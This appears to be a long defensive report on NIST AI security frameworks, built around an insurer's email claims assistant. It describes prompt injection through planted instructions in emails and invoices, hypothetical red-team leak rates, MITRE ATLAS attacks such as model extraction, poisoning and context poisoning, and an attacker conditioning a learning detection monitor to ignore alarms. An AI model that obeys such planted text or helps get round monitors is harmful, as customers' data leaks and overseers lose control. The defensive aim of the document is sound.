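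Even specialists mix up the names. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a standard for approving high-risk systems, both call the AI RMF the "NIST RMF". The second paper criticises the AI RMF for stopping short of authorisation. The older RMF includes that step, in which a senior official decides whether a system may operate.

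If a client asks the insurer to "follow the NIST RMF", the insurer should ask for the document number, which is AI 100-1 for the AI RMF.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular technology, sector or use. NIST published the Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions in it, with each action linked to one of the four functions.

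Information security is one of the twelve areas. The profile covers how generative AI can help attackers and what new targets it gives them. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online summary, lists prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction among the attacks that the profile added. Under MEASURE 2.7, NIST suggests red teaming against such attacks. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) also cites the profile's measures on testing before deployment and disclosing incidents.

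This fills part of the gap in MEASURE 2.7. The profile names planted instructions as an attack, which a tester who reads only the original subcategory might never try. It doesn't set an acceptable success rate for such attacks or explain how to restrict a lookup tool. It was also written before agents were widely used. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that people outside NIST have proposed a further profile for systems that act through tools.

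### Where the revision stands

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in a March presentation, and its AI resource centre's website describes a revised version as "in progress". NIST does not appear to have published a draft as of early December 2026, so version 1.0 remains current.

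The deletions the White House ordered do not concern security. They would most obviously affect GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and possibly MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. NIST could make other changes at the same time. It would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Until the revision is published, an organisation that cites subcategories in contracts or policies would be wise to name the framework version, in case the subcategory numbers change.

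### Whether the framework is too general

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that the AI RMF lacks the detail about threats that security practitioners need every day. *CORTEX* objects that the framework contains no formal method for quantifying risk. *AI Deployment Authorisation* argues that an organisation can comply with it fully and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. All three propose their own frameworks, so they have a reason to stress what NIST left out, but they describe the AI RMF correctly on these points.

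NIST never meant organisations to rely on the AI RMF alone. The framework applies to any AI system in any sector, and a list of controls for a claims assistant would be little use to the maker of a medical scanner. Cybersecurity Dive lists more specific documents that followed, including the Generative AI Profile and the draft Cyber AI Profile. Private organisations have also linked the framework's outcomes to controls. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compared all 72 subcategories with Saxton's own list of controls, and judged that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part. Such a comparison can help an organisation choose controls, but it does not show that they stop attacks.

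The reply holds only in part for the claims assistant. Using only the AI RMF, the insurer's teams could identify the planted instruction as a risk, test for it, find that records leak and postpone the launch. But the 72 subcategories don't include limiting the lookup tool to the sender's records. If the teams followed NIST's reference to the older RMF, they would reach SP 800-53, which includes least privilege. They would still have to work out how to apply least privilege to an assistant that serves every customer, which is the problem the NCSC's advice addresses.

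So the criticism applies mainly to organisations that stop at the AI RMF. The reply is weaker for agents and incidents, because some of the detailed guidance does not exist yet. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff noted that there were no consensus standards for agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists as future work both updating NIST's incident response guidelines and clarifying who is responsible for what.

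There is also little evidence on whether using the AI RMF makes systems more secure. When NIST published the framework in 2023, it planned to evaluate its effectiveness later, and encouraged organisations to check whether the framework had improved their management of AI risks. The insurer could do so by comparing test results and incidents before and after adopting the framework, though a year with no known leaks might include some that went undetected.

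## How NIST is extending its cybersecurity guidance to AI

According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the people the agency consulted felt strongly that its work on AI security should build on existing guidance. NIST is therefore adapting the CSF, the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls and its practices for writing secure software, all of which security teams already use, rather than writing a separate security framework for AI. Most of the new documents are still drafts or outlines.

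### From outcomes to controls

The documents form layers, from general outcomes to specific controls. The claims assistant should open only the records it needs, and the insurer could follow that requirement through the documents.

Under PR.AA-05, a subcategory outcome in the CSF's Protect function, an organisation sets out in a policy the access permissions for both employees and programs, enforces and reviews them, and follows least privilege.

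For each of those outcomes, NIST's Cyber AI Profile notes what AI changes, proposes a priority and lists matching controls from SP 800-53.

SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), contains the controls themselves, which cover human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. Control AC-6 applies least privilege to users and to processes acting on their behalf. The claims assistant is such a process, but AC-6 doesn't specify whom it acts for. The assistant needs every customer's record if it acts for the insurer, but only one record if it acts for the customer who wrote the email.

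An overlay could settle this. NIST explains that whoever writes an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves blank. An overlay for agents might add to AC-6 the NCSC's advice to limit an agent to the access of the person whose message it is processing. It might also set a retention period of one year in AU-11, the control on keeping audit records, which leaves the period blank. Both examples are invented, because NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents.

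SP 800-218A applies earlier, while a developer is building the model or the software around it. NIST (2025) lists it among its cybersecurity work on AI as *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. (A dual-use foundation model is a powerful general-purpose model that people could also use to cause serious harm.) The document extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to models, for example by adding the practice of checking the integrity of training data before using it. Most of this work is the supplier's. The insurer could use the document to prepare questions before buying a model, and would have to do some of the work itself if it fine-tuned one.

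| Document | What it contributes | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 | Outcomes for any cybersecurity programme | Final since 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | What AI changes about each outcome, with proposed priorities | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 | A catalogue of controls for any information system | Final; Revision 5 dates from 2020 |
| Control overlays | Controls selected and adapted for particular kinds of AI system | A concept paper and one annotated outline |
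| SP 800-218A | Practices for developing models and AI systems securely | Final since July 2024 |

### How the Cyber AI Profile works

A community profile applies the CSF to the shared concerns of a group of organisations. NIST has made them for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others. The Cyber AI Profile is for any organisation that uses or develops AI or has to defend itself against attackers who use it. Megas and colleagues assume that the organisation already has a security programme. They deliberately leave "AI" undefined, and their examples range from language models to search engines and scheduling software.

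The draft has six tables, one for each CSF function, which together cover all 106 CSF subcategories. Each row starts with the CSF outcome and any considerations that apply to AI generally. It then has a column for each focus area: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI in cyber defence) and Thwart (withstanding attacks that use AI). Each column contains a proposed priority:

- Priority 1 (high) is for the most critical outcomes, which an organisation should typically address first.
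- Priority 2 (moderate) is for those to address next.
- Priority 3 (foundational) is for outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent.

In the Govern table, 6 of the 31 subcategories have priority 1 under Secure, 10 have priority 2 and 15 have priority 3. These priorities do not indicate how hard an outcome is to achieve. In the Identify table, three risk assessment outcomes have priority 1 in every focus area: finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats, and estimating how likely and how harmful an attack would be. Their high priority seems right, since a security team that doesn't know about prompt injection will not look for it.

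Megas and colleagues wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where they found nothing specific to AI, including beside some high-priority items. For example, GV.SC-07, on monitoring the risks from suppliers, has priority 1 under Secure, although the way to handle those risks stays largely the same. A high priority therefore doesn't mean that the security team has to learn anything new.

### The row on roles

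GV.RR-02 is the outcome that an organisation establishes, communicates and enforces roles, responsibilities and authorities for managing cybersecurity risk. The general consideration in its row is that a human has responsibility for the actions of an AI system. The rest of the row reads as follows, in brief:

| Focus area | Priority | Consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 3 | Organisations decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. |
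| Defend | 1 | Organisations define and assign responsibility for defensive actions driven by AI, such as automatic blocking. |
| Thwart | 2 | Organisations assign people to strengthen their systems' defences and resilience. |

Under Defend, Megas and colleagues also say that AI agents could reduce the workload of security staff by monitoring networks and checking defensive actions.

The row lists six SP 800-53 controls, including PM-2, on appointing a senior official to run the security programme, and PM-23, on setting up a body to govern data. NIST wrote these controls for organisations in general. An insurer could follow both PM-2 and PM-23 and still have nobody accountable for an email the assistant sends overnight.

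The row gives no reason why responsibility has priority 1 for defensive AI and only 3 for other AI systems. One possible reason is that an automatic block takes effect in seconds and can cut off customers or employees, so someone needs to be in charge of it before it is switched on. But the claims assistant also acts without review, and it can send out medical reports. If the insurer's security team buys a tool that blocks suspicious senders, the draft gives higher priority to assigning responsibility for that tool than for the assistant.

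GV.RR-02's priority of 3 looks even odder beside the neighbouring row, GV.RR-04, which covers including cybersecurity in human resources practices. GV.RR-04 has priority 1 under Secure, with a consideration about understanding a model's limits and telling users what to do when it makes mistakes. An organisation that followed the priorities literally would train its staff before deciding who was accountable for the system. The insurer would do better to treat GV.RR-02 as priority 1, which the draft allows.

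### Outcomes in Protect and Detect

AI changes some security outcomes much more than others. Under outcome PR.DS-01, in the Protect function, an organisation protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data. NIST uses encryption of stored data as an example of a practice that AI does not materially change, because encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other data. The insurer's security team can encrypt a fraud model the same way it encrypts payroll files. However, encryption does not remove poisoned data that was already in the training set, so protecting integrity requires other checks.

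Under DE.CM-09, in the Detect function, an organisation monitors its hardware, software and data for signs of trouble. Conventional monitoring could do this and still miss a planted instruction. ID.AM-03, in the Identify table, could help and has priority 1 under Secure. Megas and colleagues recommend sorting network traffic into four groups: traffic from employees, ordinary automated processes, AI tools and outside sources. Once the insurer can tell the assistant's lookups from those of its claims staff, it can raise an alarm whenever the assistant opens two customers' records while answering one email. The alarm would not depend on recognising the attacker's wording.

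A detection system can also become a target. Megas and colleagues describe one that keeps learning from daily activity on a network. An attacker who works out what sets off its alarms could set them off repeatedly without harming the network. The system might learn that these alarms are false and stop raising them, so the attacker could later do the same thing unnoticed. To prevent this, Megas and colleagues suggest turning off continuous learning or checking the data the system learns from.

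### How the AI RMF and the CSF compare

The draft cites many outside sources of guidance, including the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, but none of its rows reference the AI RMF. According to a footnote, NIST was revising the AI RMF and would include it in a future version of the draft. The draft covers only cybersecurity. A security team that relied on it alone would therefore have no reason to check whether the assistant refuses more claims from one district than another.

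The table below compares the two frameworks on four subjects. The pairings are the author's own, not NIST's.

| Subject | AI RMF outcome | CSF outcome | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | GOVERN 2.1: roles and lines of communication for AI risks are clear and documented | GV.RR-02: roles for cybersecurity risks are established, communicated and enforced | The AI RMF covers every kind of AI risk. The CSF includes enforcement. |
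| Suppliers | GOVERN 6.1: policies address AI risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights | GV.SC-05: contracts include requirements on cybersecurity risks | The AI RMF covers more kinds of harm. The CSF outcome gives the organisation something to hold a supplier to. |
| Testing | MEASURE 2.7: the organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience | ID.RA-01: the organisation identifies, validates and records vulnerabilities | The AI RMF produces an assessment of the AI system, and the CSF a list of weaknesses to deal with. |
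| Incidents | MANAGE 4.3: the organisation tracks incidents and errors and tells those affected | RS.MA-01: the organisation carries out its response plan, with relevant third parties, once it declares an incident | The AI RMF includes errors without an attacker. The CSF relies on someone declaring an incident. |

The AI RMF and the CSF treat incidents differently, which matters for the mix-up between two customers with the same name. The AI team could meet the AI RMF outcome by recording the error and telling the people affected, but the CSF response plan starts only if someone recognises a security incident. The AI team therefore needs to tell the security team about errors that expose data, even when no one suspects an attack.

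The CSF covers suppliers in much more detail than the AI RMF. It has ten subcategories on supply chain risk, from choosing a supplier to what happens after the contract ends, whereas the AI RMF has four main ones on third parties. The draft profile adds that data belongs in the supply chain. Megas and colleagues write that organisations should give the origin of data as much weight as that of software and hardware. They also suggest an AI software bill of materials, a list of an AI system's components. The insurer's list would include the supplier's model, any fine-tuning data from a contractor and the connector to the customer database.

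### What NIST has published on control overlays

NIST began the overlay project after participants in a workshop on the profile asked for more practical help. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed a plan in August 2025. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026. The overlays will be voluntary.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases:

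1. Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
2. Using and fine-tuning predictive AI
3. Using a single AI agent
4. Using several AI agents together
5. Security controls for AI developers

All five concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. They will draw on SP 800-218A and NIST's classification of attacks.

So far the project page lists only the concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST released as a discussion draft on 8 January 2026. According to slides by NIST (2026), that overlay is to include a sample risk assessment and a mapping from risks to controls. The slides also show that the planned publication, IR 8605, will have an overview and four volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, development and agents.

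The timetable has slipped. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft for one use case early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In May 2026, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST expected to release the draft for predictive AI that summer. It quoted Pillitteri, who leads the work at NIST, as saying that "everything does have to move faster". The project page, last updated on 20 October, still did not list the draft. The slides scheduled the whole series for 2026 to early 2027.

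NIST's order of publication does not suit the insurer very well. The outline would help with the model that sorts photographs of damage, because that model is predictive. The claims assistant uses generative AI and acts as an agent, and NIST has published no detailed controls for either use case. But organisations can customise the SP 800-53 controls themselves, so the insurer's two teams could write a short overlay and compare it with NIST's version later. They could start with AC-6 and the rule that the lookup tool opens only the sender's records.

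### What practitioners asked for

NIST developed the profile through several rounds of consultation and summarised the results in slides (NIST, 2026). Respondents to a concept paper in February 2025 confirmed that organisations wanted guidelines and agreed that the CSF was the right starting point. Participants in a workshop that April supported the general direction and proposed priorities, and working sessions that summer refined these for each focus area.

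In August 2026, NIST published two reports titled *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. Megas, Snyder and Patrick (2026) cover the April 2025 workshop. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) cover the January 2026 workshop, where participants discussed the preliminary draft of the profile. The second report's main themes include governance, how attackers can reach AI systems, and how to keep the profile stable as the technology changes.

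According to a NIST blog post, participants in the January meeting wanted use cases, more examples involving agents, help with testing, and a workbook they could filter instead of long printed tables. Smaller organisations in particular needed practical material as well as advice on managing risk across the enterprise. Participants also described new ways of governing AI, such as multidisciplinary committees and chief AI officers, but hadn't settled how to handle accountability for AI security. This makes the priority of 3 for GV.RR-02 under Secure look even less convincing.

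Participants also asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because detailed guidelines would soon be out of date. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for practical help in a single document. NIST's use of separate overlays for the detail is a reasonable answer because the profile can stay general, but it won't help organisations much until NIST publishes the overlays.

### Whether the priorities are useful

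Megas and colleagues call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expert judgement. They do not rank the outcomes by how often attacks occur or how much damage they cause. But under the draft, an organisation can raise or lower any priority to suit its circumstances. They also say that "foundational" does not mean low priority, since every outcome deserves consideration.

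The first answer is fair, because expert judgement can be a useful starting point when good data is scarce. The second is weaker, because an organisation with money for ten improvements and a list with three levels will probably postpone the items on the third level, whatever NIST calls them.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and by April 2026 it preferred to drop the priorities. In its discussion essay, NIST acknowledges that commenters found the system unclear. Priorities may differ between a hospital and a shop, go out of date quickly, or conflict with those in another CSF profile that the same organisation uses. NIST also worried that a low ranking could make it harder for a security team to fund something its organisation considers critical.

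These are good reasons, but NIST's preferred option goes further than the main requests in its summary of the comments. Commenters asked for different terms, another level, better definitions and a clearer method. Two of the four options NIST considered would have kept the priorities and applied the scoring rules consistently, which suggests that the draft sometimes applied them inconsistently. Without any ranking, a small firm with one security specialist would have to work through 106 outcomes and set its own priorities.

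Another option was to replace the priorities with a scale showing how much AI changes each practice. This would also depend on judgement, but it would probably be more useful to organisations with separate security and AI teams. The security team could handle the practices that AI barely changes, such as encrypting stored files, and the two teams could discuss the rest.

NIST also plans to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters found ambiguous. Its preferred wording, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", is more accurate because it describes what NIST found. But NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase still treats the existing security programme as sufficient for AI systems in such cases. NIST chose it over a version that reminded organisations to apply safeguards to an AI system's connections, outputs and actions. For the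 claims assistant, that reminder would have covered the lookup tool and the outgoing email, where a planted instruction causes harm.

### Using guidance that is still changing

Megas and colleagues warn that significant changes are possible before NIST finalises the profile. NIST planned to issue the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. In November, the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST also still plans to update SP 800-61, its incident response guidelines. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), which covers managing technology risks across an organisation, is only a draft.

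NIST's guidance has gaps, and they are widest for agents. The insurer can still use the CSF and SP 800-53, which are final and already apply to the computers, accounts and software around the model. The draft profile can help the two teams find questions they have overlooked, but it is a poor basis for a contract or an audit. If a supplier promised to meet "all priority 1 outcomes", the next version might remove that category. The insurer would be safer citing CSF subcategories by number and adding its own requirements for the assistant.

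## Where AI and security teams must work together before an incident

NIST hasn't finished its detailed guidance for agents, so the insurer's AI and security teams have to work out much of the claims assistant's protection themselves. Before an incident, they need to work together on five tasks: listing the AI systems in use, identifying how someone could attack those systems, testing them, receiving reports of flaws, and setting up monitoring.

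### An inventory of AI systems

The first thing the teams produce together is an inventory. For the claims assistant and its surroundings, it might look like this:

| What to list | Example entry | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's language model, with its exact version | AI team |
| Data sources | Customer records, policy documents and the list of approved repair firms | The AI team knows what the assistant reads, and the security team knows who can edit it |
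| Prompts | The current version of the standing instructions | AI team |
| Tools | Record lookup and outgoing email | AI team, with the access rules from the security team |
| Agent identity | The account the assistant uses to open records | Security team |
| Unapproved use | Adjusters who paste medical reports into a free chatbot | Possibly neither team |

Teams can easily overlook which account the assistant uses. If it shares one with claims staff, the access log won't show whether a person or the assistant opened a record.

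To find unapproved use, the security team can look for traffic to AI services, new browser extensions and subscriptions on company cards. The AI team can ask the adjusters what they need the chatbot for and perhaps offer an approved alternative. If the security team only blocks the site, some adjusters may switch to their own phones, where the insurer can't monitor their use. An AI team working alone would probably build the inventory from the projects it has approved, which would leave out the adjusters' chatbot. It could also miss AI features added by updates to software the insurer already uses.

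### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of software. When someone discloses a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to find which of its systems contain that component. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued in July with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries, covers software in general. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that people sometimes call it an "SBOM for AI".

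In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published a voluntary list of what such a bill should contain at a minimum. It has seven groups of entries:

- **The bill itself:** who wrote it, when and with what tool
- **System:** its components, the flow of data between them and its intended use
- **Models:** version, producer, training methods, known limitations and any earlier model it derives from
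- **Datasets:** origin, collection method, sensitivity and licence
- **Infrastructure:** the software and hardware needed to run the system
- **Security:** safeguards, certifications and known vulnerabilities
- **Performance:** security test results and operating measures such as uptime

The entries for a model include a hash, a short value calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. Before loading its own fraud model, the insurer could recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the bill. It can't do this for the supplier's language model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The G7 group advises whoever writes the bill to mark the hash as unknown when they don't have the file.

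The G7 group acknowledges that a bill does not protect anything by itself and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The group considered an entry for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. The list also has no separate entry for standing instructions or for an agent's account. These omissions are serious for an agent such as the claims assistant, so the insurer needs its own inventory as well as the bill.

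The security team can match components to newly disclosed flaws, and the AI team knows which dataset trained which model. A bill of materials written by the security team alone might list every software package but leave the dataset entries blank. The AI team, working alone, might describe the datasets carefully in a document that scanners can't read.

### Threat modelling with MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

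Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system and what would stop them. Drawing on the firm's consulting work, Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Two public sources can supply that vocabulary.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, which many security teams already use. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under 16 goals, called tactics. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are new. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release.

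In one case study from 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model used to allocate cloud computing resources. The testers queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A security team that looked only for break-ins would have missed the attack, because the testers never touched the code. A fraudster could try the same method on the insurer's photo check.

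MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with banks, software companies and others that helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many about language models and agents.

The other source is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks. OWASP (2025) released a list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 specialists. A new edition of its list for applications built on language models followed in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* give the entries, shown here with short explanations:

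| No. | Language model applications (2026) | Agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Hijacking of an agent's goals |
| 2 | Disclosure of sensitive information | Misuse of tools |
| 3 | Excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or decisions) | Abuse of identity and privileges |
| 4 | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| 5 | Poisoning of data and models | Unexpected running of code |
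| 6 | Unbounded consumption (requests that run up costs or overload the system) | Poisoning of memory and context |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Exposure of hidden context | Cascading failures (one fault spreads through several systems) |
| 9 | Weaknesses in the index used to look up documents | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper handling of the model's output by other software | Rogue agents |

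The order of the 2026 list depends partly on opinion. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes this edition as the first to check the community's ranking against a large number of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that organisations work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the counts. Some victims may also have recorded a prompt injection only as a data leak, or never noticed it. For some entries, practitioners' views do match the incident data. Bargury singles out excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third.

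For the claims assistant, the two teams could combine ATLAS and the OWASP lists in a small threat table. Matching the columns is partly a matter of judgement.

| Threat | ATLAS technique | OWASP entry | Agreed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email or attachment contains a planted instruction | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Language models 1, agents 1 | Assume that some attempts will work, and limit what the assistant can do |
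| The assistant opens another customer's record | Tool invocation (AML.T0053) | Language models 3, agents 3 | The lookup tool opens only the sender's records |
| The reply contains another customer's data | Data leakage (AML.T0057) | Language models 2 | The mail software blocks other people's policy numbers |
| Someone adds a fake firm to the list of approved repairers | Poisoning of looked-up documents (AML.T0070) | Agents 6 | A second employee approves each change to the list |
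| An instruction in one email affects later replies | Context poisoning (AML.T0080) | Agents 6 | The software starts afresh for each customer and keeps no memory between them |

The security team knows how attackers combine steps, for example by faking a customer's address before sending the planted instruction. Without that knowledge, the table might list bad outputs but not how an attacker could cause them. The table would probably also lack its last row without the AI team, which knows whether the assistant carries anything over from one email to the next.

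ATLAS also rates how mature each technique is. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. Users can filter the website to concentrate on the more mature threats. But all five techniques in the table were rated "demonstrated" in the July 2026 release, so a security team that looked only at "realized" techniques would miss them all.

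### Security red teaming and AI evaluation

Security red teamers test whether an outsider can steal data or take control of the system. AI evaluators test whether the system behaves acceptably, mostly on the kinds of input it will normally receive. Both may call their work "testing the assistant", so a manager could easily confuse the two.

Suppose the evaluators send the assistant 1,200 ordinary questions about cover, taken from last year's emails. It answers 30 wrongly, mostly by promising flood cover that the policy excludes. A red team would probably miss these errors, because no attacker is involved and no record leaks. The red team hides an instruction in a repair invoice, and in 4 of 200 attempts the assistant sends a claim file to an outside address. The evaluators would miss this vulnerability, because none of last year's emails contained a hidden instruction.

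Fixing one problem can also create another. If the security team stops the leak by removing all attachments, the assistant may start telling honest customers that their invoices never arrived. The red team's next report would show no leaks, and the teams would find this mistake only by running a new evaluation.

The teams could agree on a release condition like this one, with figures chosen for illustration:

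1. The lookup tool and the mail software refuse every request that goes beyond the sender's own records and address. A single failure blocks the release.
2. The testers are 95% confident that the assistant answers fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about cover wrongly. With 1,200 questions, six errors would pass and seven would not.
3. The assistant completes at least 90% of ordinary tasks with every safeguard switched on.
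4. Both teams test the same versions of the model, standing instructions and tools. After any change, they repeat the tests it could affect.

The security team can accept this because the first rule doesn't depend on the model resisting every attack, and the AI team can accept it because nobody has to prove that no prompt will ever fool the model. The teams should agree on the figures before seeing any results, while neither knows which figure would delay the launch.

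### Which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities identifiers, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, so that everyone can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities assign these identifiers. Many are software makers that handle flaws in their own products.

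A number identifies a vulnerability, which is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. A weakness is a type of mistake, and an exploit is a way to take advantage of a vulnerability. For example, GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private problem report. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to the corrected releases, and credits a researcher who reported the flaw through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The underlying weakness has its own number, CWE-1427, in a separate catalogue. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* calls it "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting".

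GitLab's flaw crossed a clear boundary in a product that customers could update. A model's general tendency to follow planted instructions is harder to number, because it affects many products and no update removes it completely. In practice, AI flaws fall roughly into these groups:

| Flaw | CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A software library runs hidden code when it loads a model file | Usually | The library is a product with a specific flaw |
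| A planted instruction makes a particular product leak private data | Often | The attack breaks that product's confidentiality |
| The insurer gives its own assistant too much access | Normally not | Nobody else uses the same set-up |
| A user talks a model into writing a scam letter | Usually not | The output breaks the developer's rules, but the system's data remains secure |
| The assistant wrongly promises flood cover | No | The answer is wrong, but no attacker has crossed a security boundary |

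The second and fourth rows are debatable. The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. CVE Board minutes show that the group has drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files should receive identifiers. The group found that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, and Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

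In its advice on using AI to find and assess flaws, the CVE Program recommends not assigning an identifier if an attack requires an unsupported installation or has little relevance to real-world security. A supplier could apply the same reasoning to prompt injection. If an attack works only when a customer gives the assistant access that the supplier's instructions rule out, the supplier might call it a configuration error.

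The company that made a product often decides first whether unwanted output is a vulnerability. It knows the product best but also has a reason to call awkward behaviour "expected". A researcher who disagrees can dispute the decision within the CVE Program. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA wants AI companies more closely involved, and that they could become official reporters of vulnerabilities. This would bring in people who can reproduce a model's behaviour, but also give more companies a say over flaws in their own models.

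Zafran, a security company, argues that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems slows repairs. But assigning an identifier to every bad answer would hardly help, since the number of CVE entries is already growing. An analyst cited by Infosecurity Magazine counted an average of 174 new entries a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. Some AI flaws are better suited to other channels, such as the AI Vulnerability Database, which Zafran mentions and which classifies failures by stage of development. ATLAS accepts case studies from outsiders, and its team has started publishing rapid reports on major incidents. The rules for handling AI flaws can still be influenced, and vulnerability specialists may have the most influence. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), the largest group of participants at a July 2026 AI conference worked mainly on evaluating reports,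 assigning identifiers or coordinating disclosure.

### Handling a report at the insurer

The insurer still has to act on reports that will never receive a CVE identifier. Suppose an outside researcher reports that hidden text in an invoice made the assistant reveal another customer's claim number in 3 of 40 attempts. A security analyst who tries the invoice once has roughly a 92% chance of not seeing the leak, and may close the report. The AI team would know to repeat the attempt a few hundred times on the version the researcher used.

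The AI team could also get it wrong alone, by rewording the standing instructions and considering the matter finished once the leak stops, without telling the supplier or checking whether anyone else had used the same trick. The two teams need one public address for all reports and a simple rule for sharing them. For instance, any report of the assistant revealing, changing or blocking something could go to both teams, whatever the sender calls it. They can then decide together whether the cause lies in the model, the insurer's software or its access rules, and who else needs to know.

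### What to log

To reconstruct an attack on the claims assistant, investigators would need the following for each email:

- the message and its attachments, with the time and the result of the sender check
- the exact versions of the model, standing instructions and tools
- every document and record that the software added to the model's input
- every tool call, including refused ones, and its result
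- the model's output and the reply that the software sent
- a reference number that links all of these

If the log leaves out the documents the AI system looked up, nobody can tell whether a strange reply came from the customer's email or from a corrupted list of repair firms. If it leaves out the model version, the AI team may repeat the test on a model that behaves differently. The supplier may hold some of this evidence. The G7 group's bill of materials can include what a supplier logs, so the insurer can ask for that information before signing a contract.

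According to CyberDefenders, most teams find that nobody records model queries to detect attempts to copy the model, or audits prompts and tool calls. The company sells security training and cites no survey, so its claim is better evidence of what to check than of how common these gaps are.

A full log puts privacy at risk, because employees with no reason to read a claim might be able to read the customer's medical report in the log. But if the text is deleted quickly, security teams can't check it for earlier attacks. EchoLeak became public about five months after its discoverers reported it to Microsoft, so a company that kept logs for 30 days could not have checked most of that period.

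A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. The first would contain times, versions, tool calls and record numbers, but no message text, and the insurer might keep it for a year. The second would contain the full text, encrypted, for perhaps 60 days. Opening it would require a stated reason and approval from someone outside the investigation. If an alert went off, the software would keep the relevant text for longer. If the insurer discovered an attack after eight months, it could still see that the assistant had opened the wrong person's record, though not the text that caused it. Record numbers can identify people too, so the first log also needs access limits.

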